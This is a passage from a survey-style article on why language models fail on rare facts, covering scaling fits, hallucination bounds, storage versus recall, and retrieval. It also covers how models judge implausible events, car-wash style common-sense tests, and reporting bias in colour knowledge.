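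For a model with 70 billion parameters and a topic with 10,000 works, z = 1.48 × 1.845 + 0.46 × 4 − 5.19 = −0.62, and the predicted quality is 0.35. If the topic has only 1,000 works, z drops by 0.46 and the predicted quality falls to 0.25. A model needs 10^(0.46/1.48), or about 2.05, times as many parameters to reach the same predicted quality on a topic ten times rarer, which here means 143 billion.

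The formula accounts for about 60% of the variation across 384 combinations of model and topic (R² = 0.599). Model size alone accounts for 42%, and topic frequency adds 18 points. Differences in training probably explain much of the rest, since models of equal size differed by as much as 0.23 in quality. The average scores of some of the 38 models show how much closed-book recall had improved by spring 2026.

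| Model | Parameters (billions) | Quality over 24 topics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (base) | 405 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | undisclosed | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | undisclosed | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,600 | 0.85 |

Even the best of these models did poorly on the rarest topic. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout, while the formula gives 0.91 and 0.56. The published constants imply that a model would need about 33 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on rural dropout, while Smith and colleagues estimate about 50 trillion. Both estimates extend the formula far beyond the model sizes it was fitted to.

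The models also chose which papers to list, which complicates the meaning of S. A request for ten references on energy can draw on millions of works, including many famous ones, while the rural topic has about 32 right answers. Part of the effect of S must come from this difference in supply, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that S mixes supply with frequency. The citation counts of the papers that models recalled correctly are better evidence about frequency. The median was 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter base model, so the larger model recalled papers that other authors mention less often.

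The smallest models mostly wrote references by filling in a pattern. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B cited an author named Smith in all 24 topics.

### Rare facts in newer models

Developers have made small models much better at reasoning since 2022, but Li (2026) argues in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that fitting more facts into them is much harder. A skill can have a compact form that covers many cases, while a university's founding year doesn't follow from anything else. If it could be any of 500 years, storing it takes about nine bits. Earlier experiments suggest that a model can store only about two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

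Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity. The hardest levels include questions about computer scientists with few citations, where the model has to name the person's field and one real paper, system, co-author or institution. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of size (R² = 0.91). At a given size, newer models were no better than older ones. The fit is somewhat inflated because Li dropped questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right. It also describes overall accuracy, which is easier to predict than a score on a single topic. But if better training had let models store facts in far fewer parameters, newer models would probably have scored higher than older ones of the same size.

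In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight small models on the same public Wikipedia text, using four network designs, two of them not transformers. When a fact's subject and object appeared together in at least 1,024 sentences, the models picked the right answer from a list 79% to 89% of the time. For rarer pairs, the range was 26% to 33%. The dependence on frequency is therefore not unique to transformers.

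In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) used a stricter count than Kandpal and colleagues. They searched the 97 million training documents of the nanochat models for each question's answer, and had another language model check whether each passage they found answered the question. They then sorted the questions by the number of such documents into rare (1 to 5), low (6 to 20), medium (21 to 50) and high (51 or more). In models with about two billion parameters, accuracy more than doubled from rare to high. A model with 561 million parameters answered almost nothing at any frequency. A 1.9-billion-parameter model got 19.6% of Natural Questions right when the search found a document with the answer, and 0.8% when it found none, so chance or clever guessing probably explains few of the correct answers.

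The largest survey of rare facts covers Arab culture, which English-language tests tend to miss. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) drew 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia and wrote a question about each in Arabic and in English. They asked five open models of 8 to 120 billion parameters every question eight times. They counted a fact as known if at least 75% of the answers were right, and as unknown if fewer than 25% were.

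Depending on the model and language, 67% to 93% of the facts were unknown. Even among the tenth of facts from the most-viewed pages, at least 58% were unknown for each model. The grading program sometimes rejected correct answers, so the true shares of unknown facts are somewhat lower. Going from 12 to 31 billion parameters in the Gemma family raised the share of known Arabic facts from 6.5% to only 12.9%.

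The models also lacked many of the same facts. Of the facts that at least one of two models from different developers lacked, both lacked 75% to 91%. Of the facts that at least one had learned, both had learned 16% to 61%. The paper's title refers to the shared gaps, which is a little misleading, because when almost everything is unknown, the unknown facts overlap heavily by chance. The overlap in learned facts was 5 to 12 times what chance would produce, compared with 1.1 to 1.6 times for the facts they lacked. This is roughly what one would expect if all five models had learned from similar web text and picked up the facts it repeats most.

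### Why rare facts are hard to keep

Smith and colleagues attribute the pattern to interference between facts, which share storage because a model has to represent far more of them than it has independent dimensions. One can picture each fact as a direction in a space with N dimensions. Two random directions overlap by about 1/√N, which is 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.01 in 10,000, so when the model reads out one fact, it also picks up a little of the others. A fact's signal grows with how often the fact appeared in training, and the model recalls the fact only if that signal exceeds the background from all the others. More parameters lower the background and more text raises the signal, so size and frequency can partly substitute for each other in the formula.

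The explanation fits the data but doesn't follow from them, because it also needs three assumptions about how signal, storage and frequency grow, which Smith and colleagues couldn't test separately. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, provide some support. In Li's data, their total number of parameters predicts their factual knowledge better than the number used per token does (R² of 0.67 versus 0.41). Total size should matter if stored facts interfere with one another in a shared space, but it should also matter if each parameter can hold only a limited number of bits, so the result doesn't favour interference over limited capacity.

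*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews several other reasons models fail on rare facts. A model learns a little each time a rare fact appears, but training on common text can overwrite what it learned before the fact appears again. Rare names also tend to split into many tokens, which makes them harder to learn. Later training may discourage a model from answering obscure questions. The usual methods for choosing the next token discard the least likely candidates, which sometimes include the correct rare name.

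A more helpful question might recover a fact that other facts interfere with, but not one that later text has overwritten. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) attributes some wrong answers to interference. In Li's summary, popular knowledge suppresses less popular knowledge, and the rate of false answers rises with the logarithm of popularity. GPT-J named Google instead of Nokia as the owner of Bell Labs, which would be an example if the model had stored the right owner.

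### Facts that the text never states

A model cannot store a fact that was never in its training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show how to estimate how often a model will be asked for such facts. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

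Suppose a training collection contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20% of them concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else in the collection. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the rest of the collection doesn't include that person's birthday. The next new statement we come across is in nearly the same position as the one we removed, so there is also about a 20% chance that the collection doesn't include the birthday it gives. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing. Kalai and colleagues call the 20% the singleton rate, sr.

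If a model then gets birthday questions in the same proportions as the training text, about 20% will concern people whose birthdays it has never seen. A guess has one chance in 365 of being right. The model could avoid the error by writing "I don't know", but pre-training rewards it for giving dates about as often as the text does. The theorem, which holds with at least 99% probability, is:

error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

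E is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the text, and pre-training tends to make it small. In the example, the floor is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 18% minus δ.

Once-mentioned facts serve only to estimate how many facts were never mentioned, so a model with a perfect memory would get every once-mentioned fact right and still could not get its error rate below the floor. Kalai and colleagues prove that a method exists whose error rate is no higher than about sr. Real models also forget or fail to find some of what they have read, so their error rates on rare facts can be well above the floor.

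The argument assumes that answers follow no pattern, which is roughly true of birthdays but not of facts such as a person's country, which a name may suggest. It applies to base models, and further training can teach a model to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who train for high scores also train their models to guess.

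An earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala (2023), *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, gave a similar bound, but its setup had no questions or option to decline. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relationship between errors, once-mentioned facts and δ in trained models, and found that its strength varied too much between models and data sets to treat the bound as an equation. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier bound becomes uninformative once the training collection is large enough relative to the number of possible statements it leaves out. The singleton rate is useful for identifying where errors will come from, but it predicts a particular model's score poorly.

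### Stored but not recalled

When a model gives a wrong answer about a fact that was in its training text, it may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored the fact but not produced it when asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to measure these two failures separately in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

To test whether the model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the article's text, typically about 100 words, up to the point where the answer appears. The model either continued the text or answered a question that replaced the text's last sentence. The fact counted as stored if, over eight tries, most of the model's answers to either task were right. To test whether the model could recall the fact, they asked it four short questions without the article, two of them with subject and object swapped. The model had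 to answer each of the four correctly on most tries.

GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% when they answered without reasoning first. Scale mainly improved storage. The share of facts not stored fell from 85% in the Gemma 3 model with one billion parameters to 23% in the one with 27 billion, but stored facts accounted for a growing share of the remaining errors.

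Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. The results for Gemini-3-Pro show where rare facts are lost. The last two columns cover only stored facts.

| Wikipedia pages | Stored | Recalled directly | Recalled after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most-viewed fifth | 99.5% | 84.6% | 95.9% |
| Least-viewed fifth | 94.5% | 63.3% | 83.4% |

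Gemini-3-Pro had not stored 5–6% of the facts from the least-viewed pages, and it had stored another 35% but didn't recall them directly. Its failures on these facts were therefore mostly failures of recall. This fits better with facts interfering with each other than with later training erasing them.

The test for storage is easy to pass, though. A hundred words of the original article contain many of the words that appeared near the answer in training, so a model could complete the sentence from those associations without having a fact it can use elsewhere. Calderon and colleagues removed answers that were easy to guess, but this wouldn't remove associations learned from the article itself. The test for recall is hard to pass, because a model must answer the swapped questions, which are harder for most models whether the fact is popular or rare. Both choices widen the gap between storage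 and recall, but they apply equally to popular and rare facts, so they probably don't explain why the gap is so much larger for rare ones.

In Aijaz and colleagues' survey, by contrast, 91% to 98% of the unknown facts appeared in none of the eight answers, and they conclude that the models mostly lacked the knowledge. However, they asked bare questions, so a fact would count as unknown even if the model could have completed it in the context of its original article. Their models were also smaller, and many of their facts probably appear far less often on the web than those in Calderon and colleagues' set. The two studies are consistent if today's largest models have stored most of what Wikipedia contains in English, while smaller open models have stored little of what it contains about Arab culture. Running the storage test on the Arabic facts would settle the question, but nobody has done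 so yet.

### Longer reasoning and document retrieval

Many recent models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Calderon and colleagues found that this helps even with questions that need no working out, such as where a band played its first concert. In models trained to reason this way, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not recalled directly, and 5% to 20% of those that weren't stored. For Gemini-3-Pro, the gain was 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones. With reasoning, the models also answered more consistently over repeated tries, so the gains didn't come from more varied guesses. Reasoning may help because writing down related facts makes the right one easier to produce.

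If this is right, reasoning should help little when the facts aren't stored, and that is what Aijaz and colleagues found. Letting Gemma-4-12B reason raised its known share of Arabic facts from 6.5% to 9.0%. Moving OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting made the reasoning about 20 times as long and raised the known share from 11.5% to 16.1%. In English, the highest setting did slightly worse than the middle one. The model also used about twice as many tokens on unknown facts as on known ones, and its answers on the unknown ones were nearly always wrong.

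Retrieval, in which a search program finds documents and adds them to the model's input, doesn't depend on what the model has stored. When Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models the Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, the models were most accurate on questions with the fewest relevant documents in their training data, as people were. When Aijaz and colleagues simulated idealised retrieval for the facts Gemma-4-12B didn't know, its accuracy on the Arabic questions was 87%, compared with 8.5% when it answered directly.

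Real search programs do worse, because they sometimes return the wrong document. In Mallen and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3, retrieval corrected the model's answers to 17% of PopQA questions and spoiled its answers to 10%. The retrieved paragraph contained the correct answer in 88% of the corrected cases, but in only 14% of the spoiled ones. Most of the spoiled answers were about well-known subjects. Mallen and colleagues therefore used retrieval only for subjects whose page views fell below a threshold, set separately for each relation. This raised GPT-3's accuracy to 46.5%, about five points better than any method that treated all questions alike.

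How often an answer appears in the training text still matters when the model is given a passage containing it. In Gu and colleagues' tests, adding such a passage raised a 1.9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Natural Questions from 23% to 49%. For questions whose answers were rare in the training text, the gain was smaller than a perfect reader's would have been. With four irrelevant passages between the useful one and the question, accuracy fell to 38%.

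## Unlikely events and impossible ones

Events, like facts about named things, can be rare in text. "The car was given a parking ticket by the explorer" describes an unlikely but possible event, while "The car was given a parking ticket by the brake" describes an impossible one. Probably neither sentence appears in any training text, so counting whole sentences can't distinguish them. Counting words that appear together would favor the impossible sentence, because "brake" appears near "car" far more often than "explorer" does. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested whether open base models make this mistake and found that they usually do.

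### Possible, typical and on topic

Michaelov and colleagues separate three properties of the word that completes a sentence. The word is possible if the event described could happen. In their sentences, an event is impossible when a lifeless thing does something only a living being can do, such as issue a ticket. The word is typical if such events are common. It has high semantic relatedness if its meaning is close to the topic of the sentence, whether or not the sentence makes sense.

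Ordinary sentences tend to have all three properties, so they can't show which one a model relies on. The researchers therefore took sentences from earlier experiments on how people read, in which different endings have different combinations of the properties. "The cure for the disease was discovered by the ___" can end with "doctor" (possible, typical and related), "patient" (possible and related), "guest" (only possible), "medication" (only related) or "stamp" (none of the three).

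Each test compares two endings, and a model passes if it gives a higher probability to the sentence with the better ending. Guessing would score 50%. Each English comparison has 154 pairs and each Mandarin one has 57. The Mandarin sentences in a pair differ in the verb, so a student "hung" or "baffled" a maths problem. The table shows the published scores averaged over the models. The paper's text mentions 35 models, but its English score table lists 40, from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, and its Mandarin table lists 25.

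| Better ending | Worse ending | English average | English range | Mandarin average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 99% | 95–100% | 92% |
| doctor | medication | 93% | 86–98% | 81% |
| doctor | guest | 98% | 94–100% | not tested |
| doctor | patient | 83% | 70–90% | not tested |
| patient | stamp | 95% | 87–99% | not tested |
| patient | medication | 75% | 69–79% | not tested |
| guest | stamp | 78% | 68–85% | 55% |
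| guest | medication | 32% | 17–43% | 34% |

The last row corresponds to the explorer and the brake. No model scored above 43% in English, and the best Mandarin score was exactly 50%.

The three rows above it show that the English scores do depend on possibility. The models favour the possible ending about three times in four when both endings are related or neither is. They are right 95% of the time when relatedness also favours the possible ending, and usually wrong when it favours the impossible one, so relatedness has the larger effect in these sentences. There is little evidence that possibility matters in Mandarin, since the models scored 55% when neither ending was related.

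Michaelov and colleagues fitted a regression to the English results with relatedness, typicality and the frequencies of both words as predictors. All of them mattered, but the word frequencies improved the fit more than relatedness or typicality did. Some of the errors may therefore come from a general preference for common words, as may GPT-J's guesses of London and Google.

### Larger models and longer training

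Larger models did no better on the hardest comparison. Google's Gemma 2 models, with two and nine billion parameters, had the lowest English scores (18% and 17%), while the first-generation Gemma models scored 40% and 41%. BLOOM with 560 million parameters beat BLOOM with seven billion.

To separate the effects of size and training, Michaelov and colleagues tested ten models from Pythia, a family whose developers published many checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. The ten models have between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. Before training, the largest scored 46% on the hardest comparison, about what chance would give. Its score fell to 37% after about two billion tokens and to 29% by the end of training. From the start of training to the end, its score on "doctor" against "medication" rose from 43% to 92%. Training taught it that doctors discover cures, but also made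 it more likely to choose the medication over the guest.

Michaelov and colleagues warn that the problem may get worse as models see more text. Their evidence is limited, because the largest model they tested has 14 billion parameters. The ten fully trained Pythia models scored between 25% and 38%, with no clear trend by size.

### The same words in a different order

An earlier study, *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022), reached a milder conclusion. It tested five base models, from BERT to the 30-billion-parameter MPT, on pairs such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". Both sentences contain the same words, so neither word frequency nor relatedness to the topic can favour one of them. The models gave the possible sentence a higher probability in 93% to 98% of 128 such pairs. They gave the more plausible sentence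 a higher probability in 74% to 84% of 129 pairs such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", where the second sentence is unlikely but possible.

People's average ratings were right for 100% of the pairs of the first kind and 95% of the second. The perfect score is partly due to the method, because Kauf and colleagues kept only raters who scored the possible sentences at least one point higher than the impossible ones on a seven-point scale. People also rated the two sentences closer together in pairs of the second kind, so some of the models' errors there are on pairs that people find close too. But the models still did worse than people on pairs that people find easy. For pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", people were right 99% of the time and the models 86% to 93%. Four of the five models gave a higher probability to "The tour-guide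 chased the lion" than to "The lion chased the tour-guide".

Kauf and colleagues also tried a method based on counts. It adds two PMI scores, one for the verb with its subject and one for the verb with its object, so the total can reflect that teachers buy things more often than laptops do. The method was right on 66% of the possible and impossible pairs, and did no better than guessing on the likely and unlikely ones. The language models had evidently learned something that these counts don't contain, although they had also been trained on far more text.

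The probability of a single sentence is a poor guide to whether its event is plausible. Kauf and colleagues compared the scores of the two sentences in each pair and found correlations between 0.57 and 0.95, depending on the model and the kind of pair. This suggests that a sentence's score depends heavily on which words it contains. When they replaced the words with near-synonyms, as in "The instructor purchased the computer", the models' scores for the original and reworded sentences correlated at only 0.27 to 0.56, compared with 0.90 for human ratings.

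The two studies are compatible. Michaelov and colleagues also found that models separate typical events from impossible ones better than from unlikely ones, as the rows with "doctor" show. Kauf and colleagues always used a typical event as the more plausible sentence in a pair, so they never compared an unlikely event with an impossible one. Their swapped sentences also lacked the words that mislead models most.

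### What a model represents after reading the sentence

A low probability can have many causes, and a model might distinguish impossible events from unlikely ones without showing it in its word predictions. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for the distinction in the lists of numbers a transformer uses to represent a sentence. In their four categories, chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with yesterday inconceivable. A laptop buying a teacher also counts as inconceivable, because it breaks a requirement of the verb, not a law of nature.

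Their method needs pairs of sentences that differ in category, such as baking a cake inside a freezer and baking one inside a sigh. For each pair, they take the model's representation at the final full stop, r⁺ for the more plausible sentence and r⁻ for the other, and average the differences over n pairs:

v = (1/n) Σᵢ (rᵢ⁺ − rᵢ⁻)

The result, v, is a direction in the model's internal space. To compare two new sentences, they take the dot product of each sentence's representation with v, and the sentence with the larger result counts as more plausible. They compute a separate vector for every two categories, using whichever layer of the network works best on the original pairs.

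Lepori and colleagues then applied the vectors to other data sets, including the sentences that Michaelov and colleagues had used. In models with at least two billion parameters, the vectors matched or outperformed sentence probability for every pair of categories. They also reliably distinguished "The scientific research was funded by the traveler" from the same sentence ending in "microscope", where the probabilities were systematically wrong. These models included the two Gemma 2 models that had done worst in the earlier study. Results were mixed in smaller models.

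The vectors appear to detect more than whether the last noun names a living thing. That shortcut would separate "traveler" from "microscope", but it would give the wrong answer on the pairs from Kauf and colleagues, where the sensible sentence ends in "laptop" and the impossible one in "teacher". The vectors handled both sets, while each of the methods that Lepori and colleagues compared them with handled at most one.

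The vectors also fit people's graded judgments better than sentence probabilities do. The table gives estimates, based on Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters, of the share of people who would call an event possible.

| Event | People | From the vectors | From sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| Cleaning a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| Staying awake for five days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
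| Staying awake for five years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

This answers the claim that models cannot reliably distinguish impossible events from improbable ones, but it is a weaker answer to the finding about predictions. A GPT-style model assigns a probability to "brake" before reading it, whereas the vectors use the model's state after the full stop. That state could represent the sentence as nonsense even if the model had given its last word the higher probability.

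To test whether the distinction affects what models write, Lepori and colleagues added the vectors to the internal states of two small models as they generated text. Without an added vector, Gemma 2 completed "Someone fixed the car with a" with phrases such as "hammer and a screwdriver". With the vector for impossible events, its completions included "broken mirror" and "3D printer". As expected, the vectors for improbable, impossible and inconceivable events produced increasingly surprising completions. However, the comparison was with an unaltered model, and adding any large vector might make the text stranger. They call the evidence preliminary.

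Evidence from Turkish also suggests that plausibility only weakly influences language models' word predictions. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (Karakaş, 2026) used ambiguous sentences, such as one about the bodyguard of a fashion model who ran away from reporters. Turkish grammar allows either person to have run, but the fashion model is the more plausible choice. Plausibility strongly affected which person 86 native speakers chose. In three language models, including an instruction-tuned one with 30 billion parameters, the effect was weak, unstable or in the wrong direction. The study used only 40 sentences and scored the models by the probabilities of short continuations, the measure that Lepori and colleagues found unreliable.

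### Should I walk or drive?

Chat assistants can read a question and work out an answer, so their word probabilities matter less. Most of them still got a question wrong that spread on social media in February 2026, which asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to get one's car washed. The car has to be there, but people seldom write that down, while advice to walk short distances is common.

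Opper, which sells access to many models through one interface, asked 53 of them the question, once each and then ten more times. Only five were right every time, according to Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. In a later poll on the same site, Opper's *I want to wash my car*, 36 of 49 models chose to walk.

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tests how general the weakness is with 100 questions in 20 categories. Each question is built around a wrong answer that sounds right. One asks whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. Another asks whether to google the troubleshooting steps for an internet connection that is down. Eight chat models answered the questions, and another language model graded their answers. For four of the chat models, the table gives the share of questions that each got right in every run.

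| Model | Accuracy | Right in every run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 80.3% | 74.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 39.7% | 24.0% |

The eight models averaged 40% on questions like the car wash one, where an object has to be present. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini got none of these right. The models also averaged 40% on questions about what someone could see from a given position, and 50% on questions that depend on the scope of a word. They averaged 95% on questions about exponential growth, perhaps because puzzles about doubling lily pads are common in training text.

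Extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before answering, raised accuracy by only about three points. It helped with social intentions but hurt elsewhere, for instance by 27 points on everyday physics for GPT-5.4. These category results are fragile because they rest on few answers. Tang reports ten runs per question in one place and 300 responses per model in another, but the scores are consistent with three runs. Each category would then have 15 answers per model, and a 27-point drop would be a difference of four answers. Tang also had no formal human baseline.

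Changes to the prompt can correct the car-wash answer or make it wrong again. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, got no correct answers in 20 attempts from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the bare question. When the prompt told the model to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering, it was right 85% of the time. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 attempts with the same instructions. When those instructions were placed inside two versions of a long prompt of the kind companies use in their products, the score fell to 0% and 30%. If writing down the goal leads a model to the right answer, the model presumably has the knowledge it needs and fails to use it when it answers wrongly.

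Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) make that argument in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* with 1,145 requests that rest on an impossible premise and include numbers that invite a calculation. In one, someone wants to fuel a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 45.5% and MiniMax-M2.7 in 8.8%. The researchers kept the versions that made a strong model fail, so these scores are a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use. For cases in which a model had noticed the problem but gone along with the request anyway, the researchers removed the misleading task and asked about the underlying fact. The models could often supply it, which is unsurprising because they had already noticed the problem. In another 31% of its answers, Claude Opus 4.7 never raised the problem, and the evidence that it knew the relevant fact is weaker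 there.

### When the car can stay at home

None of these tests can distinguish a model that takes account of the car from one that recommends driving for every errand, because both answer "drive". In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tell the two apart by also asking questions without the hidden requirement, such as one about a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card.

They began with seven open models and varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. At each distance d they recorded the model's preference for walking, s(d) = log p(walk) − log p(drive), without letting it reason first. For a trip to a coffee shop, s should be positive nearby and negative far away. For a car wash it should be negative everywhere. Instead, in every model the car-wash curve had roughly the shape of the coffee-shop curve, moved down by a roughly constant amount δ:

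s_wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ

The requirement that the car be present made driving more likely by the same factor at any distance. In six models, this was not enough to outweigh the preference for walking at short distances, and they switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, did recommend driving, but its preference for walking was weak to begin with. For coffee 10 metres away, its s was 0.9, or odds of about 2.5 to 1 in favour of walking. Adding the shift of −2.5 gives −1.6, or about 5 to 1 in favour of driving. On a broader set of questions with hidden requirements, the same model scored lowest of the 14 models that Li and colleagues tested.

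The main test has 100 pairs of everyday choices that differ by a word or two, and human raters decided the correct answers. For instance, replacing a couch with a lamp makes it reasonable to carry the item by hand instead of driving. If p_A is how often a model takes the more demanding option when the requirement applies, and p_R is how often it does so when the requirement is gone, its selectivity is S = p_A − p_R. A model that always chooses to drive scores 1 − 1 = 0.

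| | p_A | p_R | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but it was overcautious in 18% of the cases that had no requirement. All ten models tested were overcautious more often than they missed a requirement, so a test made only of trick questions overstates how well each one does. The human figures also slightly overstate human performance, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to decide which questions to keep.

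Models still did worst on questions in which an object has to be present. Averaged over the ten models, p_A was 0.73 for these and at least 0.92 for every other kind of requirement. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car, the models chose to drive an average of only 46% of the time. Extra instructions reliably improved selectivity in only one of twelve combinations of prompt and model, and by 0.04. Jo's prompt might do better, but Jo tested it only on a question whose answer is to drive.

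### Which benchmarks still separate models

Standard common-sense benchmarks no longer show these differences. Tang notes that the best models score close to humans on most of them, and lists CommonsenseQA, PIQA and HellaSwag among the older tests. This is based on OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, about the same as people. Gopher scored about 16 points lower in 2021. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande, which left some room for improvement at the time.

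Scores on the newer tests vary widely between models, from 40% to 80% on BrainBench and from 9% to 55% on Wu and colleagues' set, partly because the designers looked for questions that models get wrong. The newest models tested date from mid-2026, and the car-wash question is now so well known that later models may have been trained on it.

People are also misled by words that usually go together, and on one set of less adversarial questions the strongest language models were misled less often than people were. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios and asked which of two words was the more likely completion. People were right 71% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 90% and GPT-5.2 87%. Weaker models made many of the same mistakes as people. For example, if soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, the soup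 gets colder, but people and weaker models often answered "warmer". When people were asked again later about questions they had got wrong, they tended to repeat the error.

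## Colours and quantities that text seldom states

People seldom write down what every reader knows, such as that a car has to be at the car wash to get washed, or that bananas are usually yellow. Writers have most reason to mention a banana's colour when it isn't yellow, and Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) found in *The World of an Octopus* that "green banana" is more than four times as frequent as "yellow banana" in a large collection of books scanned by Google. Obscure birthplaces are hard for models because there is too little text about them. There is plenty of text about bananas, but the more common phrase names the less typical colour, and a larger collection of the same kind would probably contain the two phrases in similar proportions.

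### What writers leave out

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, use the term reporting bias for the difference between how common something is and how often people write about it. In their data, about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" occurs 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times, or 1.9 million with "inhaled" and "exhaled" included. "Was late" is 15 times as frequent as "was on time". In the United States in 2006, motorcycles crashed about 101,000 times and planes 83 times, yet the web text mentions plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

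There are two main explanations for this bias towards mentioning unusual things. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more, so people mention a blue pencil but seldom a yellow one. People also prefer to write about what interests them, even if it is rare. The bias doesn't always make the rarer thing appear more often in text. "Brown hair" is still more frequent than "red hair", by 595,000 to 383,000, but the ratio is much smaller than among actual people.

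Text also contains indirect evidence about what is normal. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that a person has two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" suggests that dropped glasses usually break. A program that only counts neighbouring words can't use such clues, but a model that learns to predict every word of these sentences might.

### The colours of 521 objects

To test this on colours, Paik and colleagues needed to know what colours things really are. They gave crowd workers the names of 521 common objects and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how often each object appears in each of eleven basic colours. The averaged ratings give each object a distribution over colours, which for lemons is 73% yellow. A clustering program then sorted the objects into 198 that mostly have one colour (such as carrots), 208 with a few typical colours (such as apples and wine), and 115 that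 can be almost any colour (such as shirts).

For comparison they counted phrases in which a colour comes before the object's name. The estimated probability of colour c for object o is its share of all the colour phrases about that object:

P(c | o) = count(c, o) / Σ count(c′, o), summed over the eleven colours c′

They also had 14 text-only models fill in sentences such as "Most bananas are ___". The models were versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT (the last two are successors of BERT). The table shows rank correlations, which are 100 if a model puts the colours in the same order as the human ratings and about zero if the two orders are unrelated. The model columns show the best version of each model.

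| Objects | Mentions that include a colour | Book counts | GPT-2 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One typical colour | 5.6% | 41.7 | 40.3 | 47.8 |
| Two to four colours | 9.7% | 47.1 | 44.8 | 50.2 |
| Any colour | 20.3% | 43.5 | 48.1 | 52.5 |

The first column supports the idea that writers omit a colour when readers can supply it. The models did little better than the counts, even though Paik and colleagues tried ten wordings and kept the most successful one for each object. On the single-colour objects, RoBERTa's first choice was right 42.9% of the time, compared with 43.9% for the counts.

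The models' colour rankings were also closer to the book counts than to people's judgments. On an average of two rank correlations, they scored about 63 against the counts and 40 to 43 against people. This is good evidence that the models learned the distortion in the text. There is weaker evidence for Paik and colleagues' claim that the distortion affects single-colour objects most. Agreement with people was 40.1 for these objects and 42.9 for those that can be any colour, and the objects vary so much that the difference could easily be due to chance.

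### Actions, outcomes and colours in small models

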